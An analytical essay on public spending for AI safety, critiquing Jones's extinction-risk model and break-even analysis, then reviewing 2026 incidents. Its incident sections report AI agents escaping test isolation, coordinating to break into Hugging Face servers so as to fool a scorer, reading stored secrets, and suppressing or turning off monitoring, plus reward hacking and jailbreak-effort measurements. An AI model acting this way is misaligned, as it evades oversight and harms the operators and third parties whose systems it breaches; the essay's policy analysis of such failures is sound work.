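In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. Like a firm setting its security budget, they should stop when another dollar of safety is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption. This gives a condition for the best share of income to spend, s:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones suggests that it is at least 0.01, so 1 percent more spending would lower a 1 percent risk to 0.9999 percent. The value of life is $10 million divided by the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000, or about 180. Multiplying the three gives

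0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

In dollars, raising the budget by 1 percent lowers each person's chance of dying by one in a million, which is worth $10 per person at $10 million per life. The budget should therefore grow until 1 percent of it equals $10 per person, which happens at $1,000 per person, or 1.8 percent of $56,000.

### The full model

The short version treats effectiveness as a fixed number, but the first billion dollars will probably achieve more than the hundredth. Jones's full model has a curve for this:

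δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

δ(x) is the chance of extinction if each of N people spends x, and δ₀ is the chance if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove only a share φ of the risk, and the rest remains however much people pay. The last part of the formula shrinks as total spending, Nx, rises, at a speed that depends on α.

Because α is hard to interpret by itself, Jones sets it based on the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, which is half in the baseline. If the starting risk is 1 percent and half of it is removable, spending one year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.75 percent. Spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625 percent, and no amount of spending could lower it below 0.5 percent.

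| Assumption | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove (φ) | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove (ξ) | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the danger arrives (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 |
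| How fast extra consumption loses its value (θ) | 2 | Fixed |
| Yearly discount factor | 0.99 | Fixed |
| Weight on future generations | None | Fixed |

With θ at 2, a dollar matters four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, which keeps the model's optimal safety spending from pushing consumption down to starvation levels. The discount factor makes each year's well-being count 1 percent less than the previous year's. Because the danger arrives only after ten years, when a 40-year-old will have fewer years left to lose, the value of life falls from 180 to about 120 years of consumption.

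Jones solves the model for the baseline and then changes one assumption at a time:

| Case | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| One year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
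| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The baseline figure is almost nine times the 1.8 percent from the short version, mostly because spending is assumed to be more effective at lowering the risk. The curve implies that 1 percent more spending would lower the risk by 0.275 percent, 27 times the cautious guess of 0.01 percent.

To allow for uncertainty, Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the first five assumptions at random from the ranges above. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, mostly those in which the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Raising the top of the risk range from 2 to 10 percent increased the average to 20.7 percent of GDP and reduced the share of runs with a best budget of zero to 13 percent.

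In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) puts 1 percent of GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now."

### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

The baseline result fails a simple check. Giving up 15.8 percent of $85,000 every year for ten years would cost each American about $134,000 and lower the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, a quarter of what it costs.

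The cause appears to be that the model counts the protection bought by ten years of spending but weighs it against the loss of only one year's spending. The problem is also visible in Jones's figures, where removing all of the removable risk would be worth about 60 percent of one year's GDP, yet the baseline plan costs 158 percent of a year's GDP and removes two-thirds of that risk. Jones avoids this mistake in the paper's introduction by spreading the $100,000 over 10 to 20 years.

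Counting all ten years of cost has the same effect on the baseline as dividing the risk by ten. The best budget at a 1 percent risk is then zero. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the starting risk is above about 2.4 percent. The 8.3 percent budget fits a starting risk of 5 percent, and the 15.8 percent budget fits one of 10 percent.

Some people will still find those budgets persuasive. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. If one future generation counts, the corrected model also recommends spending about 5 percent of GDP even at a 1 percent risk. But it doesn't support the claim that a 1 percent risk justifies huge spending for purely selfish reasons. The simulations use the same formula, so their 8.1 percent average is too high as well.

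The short version's $1,000 per person is also a total for the whole period, so over ten years it comes to $100 a year, or 0.18 percent of consumption. For 340 million Americans, that is $34 billion a year, still 3,400 times CAISI's 2026 appropriation.

The short version supports spending $34 billion a year, while the full model supports spending nothing, even though both start from a 1 percent risk. The results differ because the first dollars have different effects in the two models. If effectiveness is always 0.01, doubling even a tiny budget lowers the risk noticeably, so a small budget must already be achieving a lot. On Jones's curve, the first dollars have no such large effect. Hardly anyone proposes spending a tenth of GDP on AI safety, so the start of the curve matters far more to real budgets than the rest.

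### How well does money reduce the risk?

Nobody has measured the curve at any point. In Jones's model, spending a year's GDP could eliminate anywhere from 0 to 99 percent of the removable risk, which is almost the full range of possible values. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, describe the effectiveness of legal and policy measures as uncertain, and had to rely on the opinions of 24 experts to identify the most promising ones. The problem extends beyond AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* describes an inability to answer basic questions about what research spending produces, for whom and how soon.

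Safety research looks far more effective in Gan's model of how an AI company divides its computing power. If the starting risk of catastrophe is 25 percent, shifting computing power from one company's customers to safety research lowers it to 14 percent, a 44 percent reduction. In Jones's baseline, spending a full year's GDP reduces the risk by 25 percent, though neither reduction is estimated from data.

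On Jones's baseline curve, the first $1 billion would remove about 0.002 percent of the removable risk and save 38 statistical lives in the United States, worth $380 million, which is less than the amount spent. If a few cheap, neglected measures could remove 1 percent of the removable risk for the same money, they would save 17,000 statistical lives, worth $170 billion. The case for spending the first $1 billion immediately therefore depends on whether such measures exist.

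Jones's main answer is that the results hold across a wide range of guesses. Before the correction, this was partly true. The model recommended spending 7.2 percent of GDP even if spending a full year's GDP would remove only 20 percent of the removable risk. But Jones also acknowledges that the best budget would be zero if spending were one-fifth as effective as in the baseline, and no one knows enough to rule that out.

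### Can a value for small risks apply to extinction?

Agencies use the $10 million figure for rules that slightly reduce the chance of a fatal crash or illness. A 1 percent chance of death is 1,000 times larger than the 1-in-100,000 risk in the earlier example, and people can't necessarily pay 1,000 times as much to avoid it. At a 50 percent risk, the same rate would have each person pay $5 million, far more than most people will ever have.

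Jones's model accounts for part of this, because each further cut in consumption hurts more when people have less left. Before the correction, valuing each life at $5 million roughly halved the model's best budget, to 8.3 percent of GDP.

Other considerations raise the value. If AI makes people much richer or lets them live longer, the lives at stake will be worth more than they are today, so Jones regards $10 million as conservative. Unlike 340 million separate deaths in a surviving world, extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. How much that matters is a philosophical question, which Jones mostly avoids by giving future people no weight. The case that includes them assumes a modest number, equal to the current population, and values each newborn's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old.

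It is hard to say which of these errors is larger. The usual value of a statistical life is probably a reasonable guide for a program that reduces each person's chance of dying only slightly, but it is a poor guide to whether a country should give up a sixth of its income.

### Would the money save more lives elsewhere?

A program that passes a cost-benefit test is better than ordinary consumption, the only alternative in Jones's model, but a government or foundation has other choices. Suppose a health program in a poor country can save a life for $5,000. With $1 billion, it would save 200,000 people. To match that across all 8 billion people alive, $1 billion of AI protection would have to lower the chance of extinction by one in 40,000. On Jones's baseline curve, $1 billion of AI protection would save about 900 statistical lives worldwide.

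This objection is strong against a donor who can give anywhere and cares equally about everyone alive today, but weaker against a government. American agencies mainly count American lives, and money that Congress withholds from AI research won't necessarily go to malaria nets. The cheapest health programs would also run out of people to help long before they had spent $310 billion a year. A donor who gives much weight to future generations may still prefer to prevent extinction, since saving a life today doesn't protect the people who would come later.

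Jones doesn't compare AI protection with other ways of saving lives, but the argument at least uses a standard government value that officials already apply to road safety and pollution.

### How much of the risk can money remove?

Jones's baseline assumes that half of the risk can be removed, but this too is a guess. Research on making AI safe helps only if the people who build AI use it. A developer racing a rival may ignore a safer method that takes longer, and someone who wants to cause harm has no reason to use one.

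Gilson reports that Jones sees the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, the same problem that leads two rival developers to skip a worthwhile security measure. Jones suggests a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research, and international agreements like those on nuclear weapons. But Jones doubts such agreements would be enough if eight billion people each had access to the equivalent of the nuclear button.

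Some of these remedies would cost a government very little. A treaty to slow AI development would require money for diplomats and inspectors, but its main drawback would be the benefits of AI that people gave up or received later. The model can't be used to evaluate such a treaty, because it assumes that AI will arrive on schedule and calculates only how much to spend in the meantime. If slowing down is the most effective way to reduce the risk, a government could take the risk very seriously and still have a small safety budget.

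### What would a $10 billion program have to achieve?

In a break-even analysis, the analyst starts with the cost of a program and calculates how much harm it would have to prevent to cover that cost. Readers then judge whether the program could plausibly prevent that much.

RAND appears to have applied cost-benefit analysis to AI in March 2026. Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026), a page on a public debate website, describes a study of whether a major national investment in trustworthy AI research could be justified under various plausible assumptions about risks, benefits and costs.

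The table shows this calculation for a program that costs $10 billion at the start. In the middle column, the research begins to prevent harm immediately and does so for ten years. In the last column, which is more realistic, the research prevents nothing for five years, works for the next five, and is then out of date. The last column also discounts later benefits by 3 percent a year, because money now is worth more than money later.

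| Yearly damage from AI without the program | Reduction needed, ten years of benefits | Reduction needed, benefits in years 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100% | Impossible |
| $5 billion | 20% | 51% |
| $20 billion | 5% | 13% |
| $100 billion | 1% | 2.5% |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | 0.25% |

In the last column, the program has to prevent about $2.5 billion of damage a year during the five years it works. That is impossible if yearly damage is only $1 billion, but if yearly damage is $100 billion, a 2.5% reduction is enough.

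Research can also fail completely. If the program has only a one-in-four chance of producing anything useful, a success has to reduce damage by four times as much. At $20 billion of yearly damage, the reduction needed rises from 13 to 51 percent, which is a lot to expect from any research program.

The yearly damage may be an average of years with very different losses. A 2 percent yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster has an expected loss of $20 billion, the same as smaller accidents that cost $20 billion every year. But a program that makes office chatbots more reliable might prevent many of the accidents and do nothing about the disaster. The 13 percent has to come from the kind of harm that the research addresses.

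Spending on trustworthy AI could also pay for itself without preventing any accidents, if it persuaded more people to use AI. If AI would otherwise add $500 billion a year to the economy, raising that by 0.5 percent for the same five years would cover the $10 billion. It makes sense for a national research program to count this benefit, though it has little to do with protection.

The yearly damage is the hardest number to estimate. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers would still be guessing about events that have never happened, but they price rare disasters professionally, and other analysts could compare their estimates.

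### Frequent accidents of moderate size

Most AI accidents will probably fall far short of extinction, and break-even analysis suits them better than Jones's model does. In 2025, Brian Jackson and David Frelinger of RAND published *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*. According to RAND, the report explores what must be true for the benefits of preventing, limiting or responding to AI harm to justify the costs. Jackson and Frelinger used past cyberattacks, accidents and natural disasters to sketch AI incidents that would cost anywhere from millions of dollars to billions or more.

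How much a measure must achieve to justify its cost depends on the size of the incidents it is meant to prevent. A measure that costs $50 million a year would break even if it prevented five $20 million incidents every two years, or if it lowered the yearly chance of a single $5 billion incident by one percentage point. The effect on smaller incidents would be easy to check after a few years because there would be enough of them to count, but confirming the lower chance of a $5 billion incident could take a century.

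Jackson argued in July 2026 that damaging incidents may become a normal part of life with AI, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents in complicated technical systems. Some accidents are inevitable, however good the safety devices, when a system's parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and there is little time to catch a mistake before it spreads. Companies are now adding AI agents, which act quickly and sometimes unpredictably, to systems that already had this problem.

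Jackson describes four futures between abundance and extinction, which differ in how much of AI's benefit is lost to accidents. Jackson gives no dollar amounts, so the figures in this table are invented. They illustrate what would happen if AI brought a country $100 billion in benefits a year and better preparation lowered the cost of accidents by 5 percent.

| Future | Yearly cost of accidents | Net benefit | Net benefit with 5% lower costs |
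|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional small accidents | $20 billion | $80 billion | $81 billion |
| Larger or more frequent accidents | $95 billion | $5 billion | $9.75 billion |
| Accidents outweigh the benefits | $103 billion | −$3 billion | $2.15 billion |
| Near-catastrophic damage | $300 billion | −$200 billion | −$185 billion |

If the preparation cost $3 billion a year, it would be a waste of money in the first future and a good investment in the other three. In the second, it would raise the net benefit by about a third after subtracting its cost.

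Jackson applies the invented figures for the second future to competition between countries. A country that adopted advanced AI three years after its rival, but had 5 percent lower accident costs, would overtake the rival's total net benefit about six years after the rival started. The six-year figure excludes the cost of preparation. If that cost were $3 billion a year from the date of adoption, catching up would take almost 12 years.

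The argument gives a government a selfish reason to pay for resilience even if there is no chance of extinction, but only if accidents are expensive. Jackson considers the first future probably the best case, because the incidents so far have been fairly cheap and have mostly hurt whoever caused them. If that continues, a country could reasonably decide to fix problems as they arise.

### What a reader has to believe

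Jones's model produces a specific budget, but accepting it means accepting assumptions about the probability of extinction, the share of that risk that spending could remove, the value of life, and the effect of spending at every level. Changing one assumption can move the budget between zero and a sixth of GDP, as happens when the model counts ten years of cost instead of one.

A break-even calculation requires only a cost, a level of damage and a view about whether the required reduction is achievable. For Jones's extinction risk, spending $10 billion breaks even if it saves 1,000 statistical lives, valued at $10 million each. Among 340 million Americans, that means lowering the chance of extinction by about one in 340,000, or removing one part in 3,400 of a 1 percent risk.

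Jones's baseline curve, which few people would call pessimistic about research, implies that $10 billion of research would save only about 380 statistical lives, even though many readers will feel that it must achieve the required change of one in 340,000. Intuition is unreliable for fractions this small, and no experiment could detect such a change. When the potential disaster is large enough, almost any program, even one that has no effect, appears to need only a tiny effect to justify its cost.

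A program can also break even when part of it costs more than it returns. In the case with $20 billion of yearly damage and a five-year delay, the first $2 billion of research might prevent 10 percent of the damage and the other $8 billion another 4 percent. The whole $10 billion program would pass, with benefits of about $11 billion, but almost $8 billion of those benefits would come from the first $2 billion of spending. The other $8 billion would return only about $3 billion, so Congress would do better to fund only the first part. To find that out, an analyst has to test each part separately, which requires some knowledge of the curve after all.

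## Do incidents and tests show that protection falls short?

Protection at leading AI companies fell short in 2026, but a lack of money explains only some of the failures. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers. OpenAI already had a monitoring system that could have raised the alarm, but wasn't running it on those tests. Other failures happened because nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably stay within its limits.

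### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents that broke into it were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, on computers that should have had no internet connection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the activity to an experimental model that the company never planned to release. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents found ways to reach the internet and set up a message board, where they helped one another cheat. Those 198 tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks they discussed there.

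OpenAI missed several chances to stop them. The table combines the company's account with two news reports, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July 5 response didn't know how significant this was |
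| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| July 4 and 5 | Agents overloaded an internal software service until it failed | Security staff rebuilt the service, which erased the message board, and testing resumed |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board | Nothing |
| July 11 to 13 | The attack on Hugging Face peaked | Nothing |
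| July 16 and 17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its own data |
| July 19 to 21 | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests, discovered that its own agents were responsible, and announced it |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

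### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes their findings for July 7 to 13. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

The most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Press reports often described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any task. They expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, but OpenAI's version didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so the break-in didn't improve their scores. Some agents recognized that the attack was unethical and refused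 to take part.

The investigators were not paid, but their access was limited. Three researchers worked at OpenAI over a total of six days, according to METR's text as copied in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The scope they agreed with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the full extent of the damage, and its plans to fix the problems. Most of the evidence on whether better protection would have stopped the attack therefore comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its current defenses work.

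### Would more money have stopped it?

Before July, OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought. It ran them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the tests that led to the break-in. When the company later ran its current monitors on records of the incident, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This result may somewhat overstate how well the earlier monitors would have worked, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve how well its monitors recognize such behavior.

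Monitoring is expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that it takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models being monitored. If the tests used $10 million of computing, monitoring them would have cost $2 million, which OpenAI could easily afford because it planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. But if OpenAI spent $10 billion a year on running models that use tools, monitoring all of them would cost $2 billion, at least twice the rough estimate for all of Anthropic's safety computing. Cost may therefore help explain why OpenAI monitored only the work it considered riskiest, but OpenAI mistakenly left out tests that encouraged a powerful model to hack.

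OpenAI had also left out the safeguards it puts around its public products. In a later experiment, the instructions and software used with ChatGPT made the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise the systems around it. OpenAI left them out because testers want to know what a model can do without restraints. Monitoring can alert staff without weakening the model, so it doesn't interfere with that goal.

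On June 27, staff received a warning and let the test continue. Spending more on alarms would not have changed that decision, but clearer rules about when to stop might have, and they cost little to write. OpenAI now expects staff responding to the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The agents' tendency to break rules is harder to fix. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) as of security. During training, some agents had earned rewards after exploiting flaws in their environment, which probably taught them to exploit such flaws more often. OpenAI is now training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. More money can pay for this research but can't guarantee that it will work.

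### What changed at OpenAI

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. The company described the "great cost and delays" of meeting its new security standards but gave no dollar amount.

The new defenses were soon tested when, on September 20, an agent in training gained limited internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. This was faster than in July, when OpenAI took about a week to learn of the break-in. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the agent's training run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it. OpenAI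 then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers of barriers.

On November 18, OpenAI described its new approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarizes the main measures. Frontier models now train without an internet connection, behind three layers of isolation. OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models to keep looking for ways out, and it monitors everything its frontier models do during research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and that also stops the models if the system itself fails.

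The 35 seconds start only when a person decides to intervene or an automatic rule triggers an intervention. In September, a person took up to 18 minutes just to acknowledge the alert. The faster switch fixes the problem that kept the September run going, but it would not have helped on June 27, when staff decided they didn't need to stop anything.

Isolation also ends before a model reaches the public. Once a model passes alignment tests, OpenAI's employees can use it for their own work, where it has access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's good behavior and on monitoring, both of which can fail. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to a lawsuit by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

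### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, Associated Press, 2026) reports that he accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from these practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, NPR, 2026) quotes the state as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

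The warnings in May and June support California's case that OpenAI could have acted sooner. They don't show that the company spent too little, because it already had the monitors. But a large penalty, like other forms of liability, could give it a stronger financial reason to invest in prevention.

OpenAI is right that it isn't alone. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one during a cybersecurity test by AISI. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, adds that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three escapes. The article attributes them to incorrect network settings in tests that Anthropic ran with outside partners. Checking those settings would probably have cost very little, so carelessness or haste explains the escapes better than a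 small budget does.

### Stolen secrets and estimated security levels

People have stolen AI secrets too. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied material about Google's AI chips and data centers for about a year, and Google discovered most of the copying only months later. In early 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of employees' discussions about the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, who learned of the theft from the New York Times more than a year later.

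Both thieves took know-how, but neither is known to have taken model weights. Ding was an insider who needed access to some of this information to do his job. Google could have restricted that access more tightly, but a major drawback would have been slower work for other engineers.

No public audit appears to give a leading company a RAND security level. The available estimates rest on interviews, judgment and companies' own statements.

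| Who made the estimate | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | No company could yet reach SL5 | Interviews with experts and analysis of attack methods |
| *America's Superintelligence Project*, 2025 | Leading companies were far from ready for high-priority state attacks | Interviews with specialists |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | A fictional leading company would be at SL2 in early 2026 | Forecasters' judgment |
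| Anthropic, May 2025 | Its strongest new safeguards targeted most non-state attackers but not the most capable states | The company's own description |

These estimates suggest that leading companies were around SL2 or SL3 in 2025, but the estimates are too old and indirect to show where any company stands now. The July incident doesn't show this either. It is alarming that the agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, but they started inside the company's systems, and RAND's levels mostly describe attackers who have to find a way in.

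More money could help a company at SL2 move up a level, because many of the measures for stopping criminal groups already exist. Reaching SL5 also requires hardware and software that nobody sells yet, so a company can't get there quickly however much it spends.

### Was the government ready for Claude Mythos Preview?

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the organizations in Project Glasswing access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the model "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". Yet weeks after the release, the US cybersecurity agency CISA still had no access.

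A larger CISA budget would not necessarily have solved this, because Anthropic controlled who could use the model. An advance agreement about which agencies get early access would have cost almost nothing. Money would matter more once CISA had access, since it would need skilled staff to use the model and help the owners of vulnerable systems fix them.

It is hard to say how much the lack of access mattered. Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. A model that finds more flaws gives programmers more to repair, while one that is better at exploiting them helps show which repairs are urgent and how little time is left to make them. CISA's main loss may therefore have been a useful warning about attackers' future abilities, rather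 than a long list of new flaws.

### How long do safeguards hold out?

AISI has measured how much work it takes to get past companies' misuse filters. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. AISI's experts looked for a universal jailbreak for each model, meaning one that works on a wide range of dangerous biological requests. They needed about 10 minutes to find one for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one.

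If an expert's time costs $200 an hour, the cost of a successful attack rose from about $33 to at least $1,400. That could deter a casual criminal, but a state could easily afford it. Even an amateur may succeed if someone else publishes the jailbreak. AISI also found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so better filters delayed attacks but did not prevent them.

This is still some of the best evidence that effort can improve protection within months. The improvement probably came largely from the later model's developer putting more work into its safeguards. More spending would probably help a company with weak filters, because it could use methods that others have already tried. The company with the strongest filters has no proven method to copy, so it may get less for the same money.

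Outside ratings cover more of what companies do but measure it less directly. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded eight companies in its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that might surpass human abilities.

An expert panel based these grades on public information and companies' survey answers, so a company can raise its grade by publishing more, even if its defenses stay the same. The institute's choice of questions also reflects its own concerns. The two top-rated companies both disclosed serious escapes by their agents in 2026, so a relatively good grade does not guarantee adequate protection.

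### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

The delay suggests Anthropic was short of time more than money. Even a company with plenty of cash can't instantly rebuild its systems or finish months of research. As with the product features it postponed in April, the main loss is probably time, which a budget wouldn't show.

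The safety benefit of the delay is uncertain. Smaller experiments continue in the meantime, and the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Even so, Anthropic may start the training run with better protection than it would otherwise have had.

### What incident records leave out

Incidents are widespread, but their number is a poor measure of how well companies protect their systems because it doesn't show how often protection succeeds. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of cases across the major AI companies.

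The public rarely learns about attacks that were stopped. Suppose one company faces 100 serious attacks a year and stops 95, while another faces five and stops none. Both have five breaches, although the first has much better defenses. A funder who looked only at breaches might conclude that the first company's security budget had achieved nothing.

Undetected failures bias the record in the opposite direction. Two companies did not notice that Anthropic's agents had entered their systems until Anthropic told them. An OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government statistics site in June, but the authorities learned of it only in September. Data theft is especially easy to miss because the owner still has the original. The most skilled spies are the least likely to leave evidence, so known thefts probably make attackers look less capable than they are.

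Better monitoring can make a company look worse. A company that has ten breaches and detects eight will report twice as many as one that has 40 and detects four. Better detection may also explain some of the increase in reported incidents since July, because Anthropic, for example, searched old test records for escapes.

METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Publishing how many runs a company checked would also help, by letting readers calculate how often incidents occur. Anthropic's three escapes in 141,000 runs amount to one in 47,000. If the company found three more in the next 1.4 million runs, the count would be the same, but the rate would be about a tenth as high.

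## Would more public money buy more protection?

More public money would buy more protection, but agencies and researchers couldn't spend a very large sum well in the first year. Hospitals and utilities could use new money within months because the equipment they need is already on sale. CAISI would probably need about three years to grow to the size its advocates want, and data centers that can resist state attackers would take longer to build. Some research problems may stay unsolved no matter how much anyone spends.

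### People and pay

The most immediate limit is the number of people who can test or secure frontier models. Entry-level offers for AI and data science jobs are about $145,000 at a mid-tier technology company and $55,000 in the federal government, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Senior staff face a similar gap. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of the federal pay scales at around $250,000, a fraction of what companies pay even a median AI specialist.

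The President can raise that ceiling. According to *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026), from the federal personnel office (OPM), agencies can normally pay up to $253,100 for critical positions, but President Trump has approved up to $400,000 for as many as 400 posts running investment programs in critical minerals and other supply chains. Paying $400,000 each to 50 AI testers who would otherwise earn $195,200, the salary in IFP's estimate, would add about $10 million a year, as much as CAISI's whole 2026 appropriation.

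Hiring would still take time. IFP's $84 million budget is about $456,000 for each of 184 employees. At that rate, CAISI's $15 million operating budget supports about 33 people. If CAISI hired five people and lost one each month, it would take a little more than three years to reach 184. In the first year it would average 57 employees and spend about $26 million, the same as IFP's price for the "limited" version. The other $58 million would go unspent unless CAISI could save it for later or spend it on contractors and computing. For comparison, Tech Force, a federal recruiting program for technologists, has hired roughly 200 people for more than 20 agencies.

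Temporary staff could help. CAISI offers guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Tech Force lets people take leave from a company and keep their deferred pay. But a tester who has deferred pay from the company being tested and expects to return there has a conflict of interest.

Higher pay also does less for the field as a whole than for one agency, because some of the agency's new employees would come from other safety jobs. Suppose 1,000 specialists earn $400,000 each, and funders raise total pay from $400 million to $500 million but draw only 100 more qualified people into the field. Average pay rises to about $455,000, and 25 percent more money buys 10 percent more work. AI agents may ease this shortage of people, since they already do part of the research at leading companies and a funder can pay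 for computing instead of salaries. How much they help depends on how much of their work people still have to check.

### Access, buildings and unsolved problems

A government can rent computing power, but it needs the developer's agreement to buy access to an unreleased model. Kraprayoon proposes a research consortium, led by DARPA and NSF, in which companies would contribute model access and computing credits. In return, government-funded researchers would work on the companies' problems, and the companies would get early use of the results. Congress could also require access by law, which would cost much less, but companies might cooperate less willingly.

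Secure buildings and chips also take years, even under Nevo's plan for a national sprint. If Congress appropriated $1 billion for a secure data center, the first year would probably be spent on design, permits and orders.

Research progress is hard to schedule. ARI judges that interpretability methods explain at best parts of a model's behavior and that no defense against adversarial attacks is reliable. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, said in 2025 that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough", according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

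More teams can raise the odds of a breakthrough if they try different things. If each of ten teams has an independent 10 percent chance of success, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one succeeds. With 20 teams, the chance is 88 percent. But if all 20 depend on the same mistaken idea, the extra ten don't improve the odds.

### Britain's Alignment Project

The best test of demand so far is the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It opened in July 2025 with more than £15 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications.

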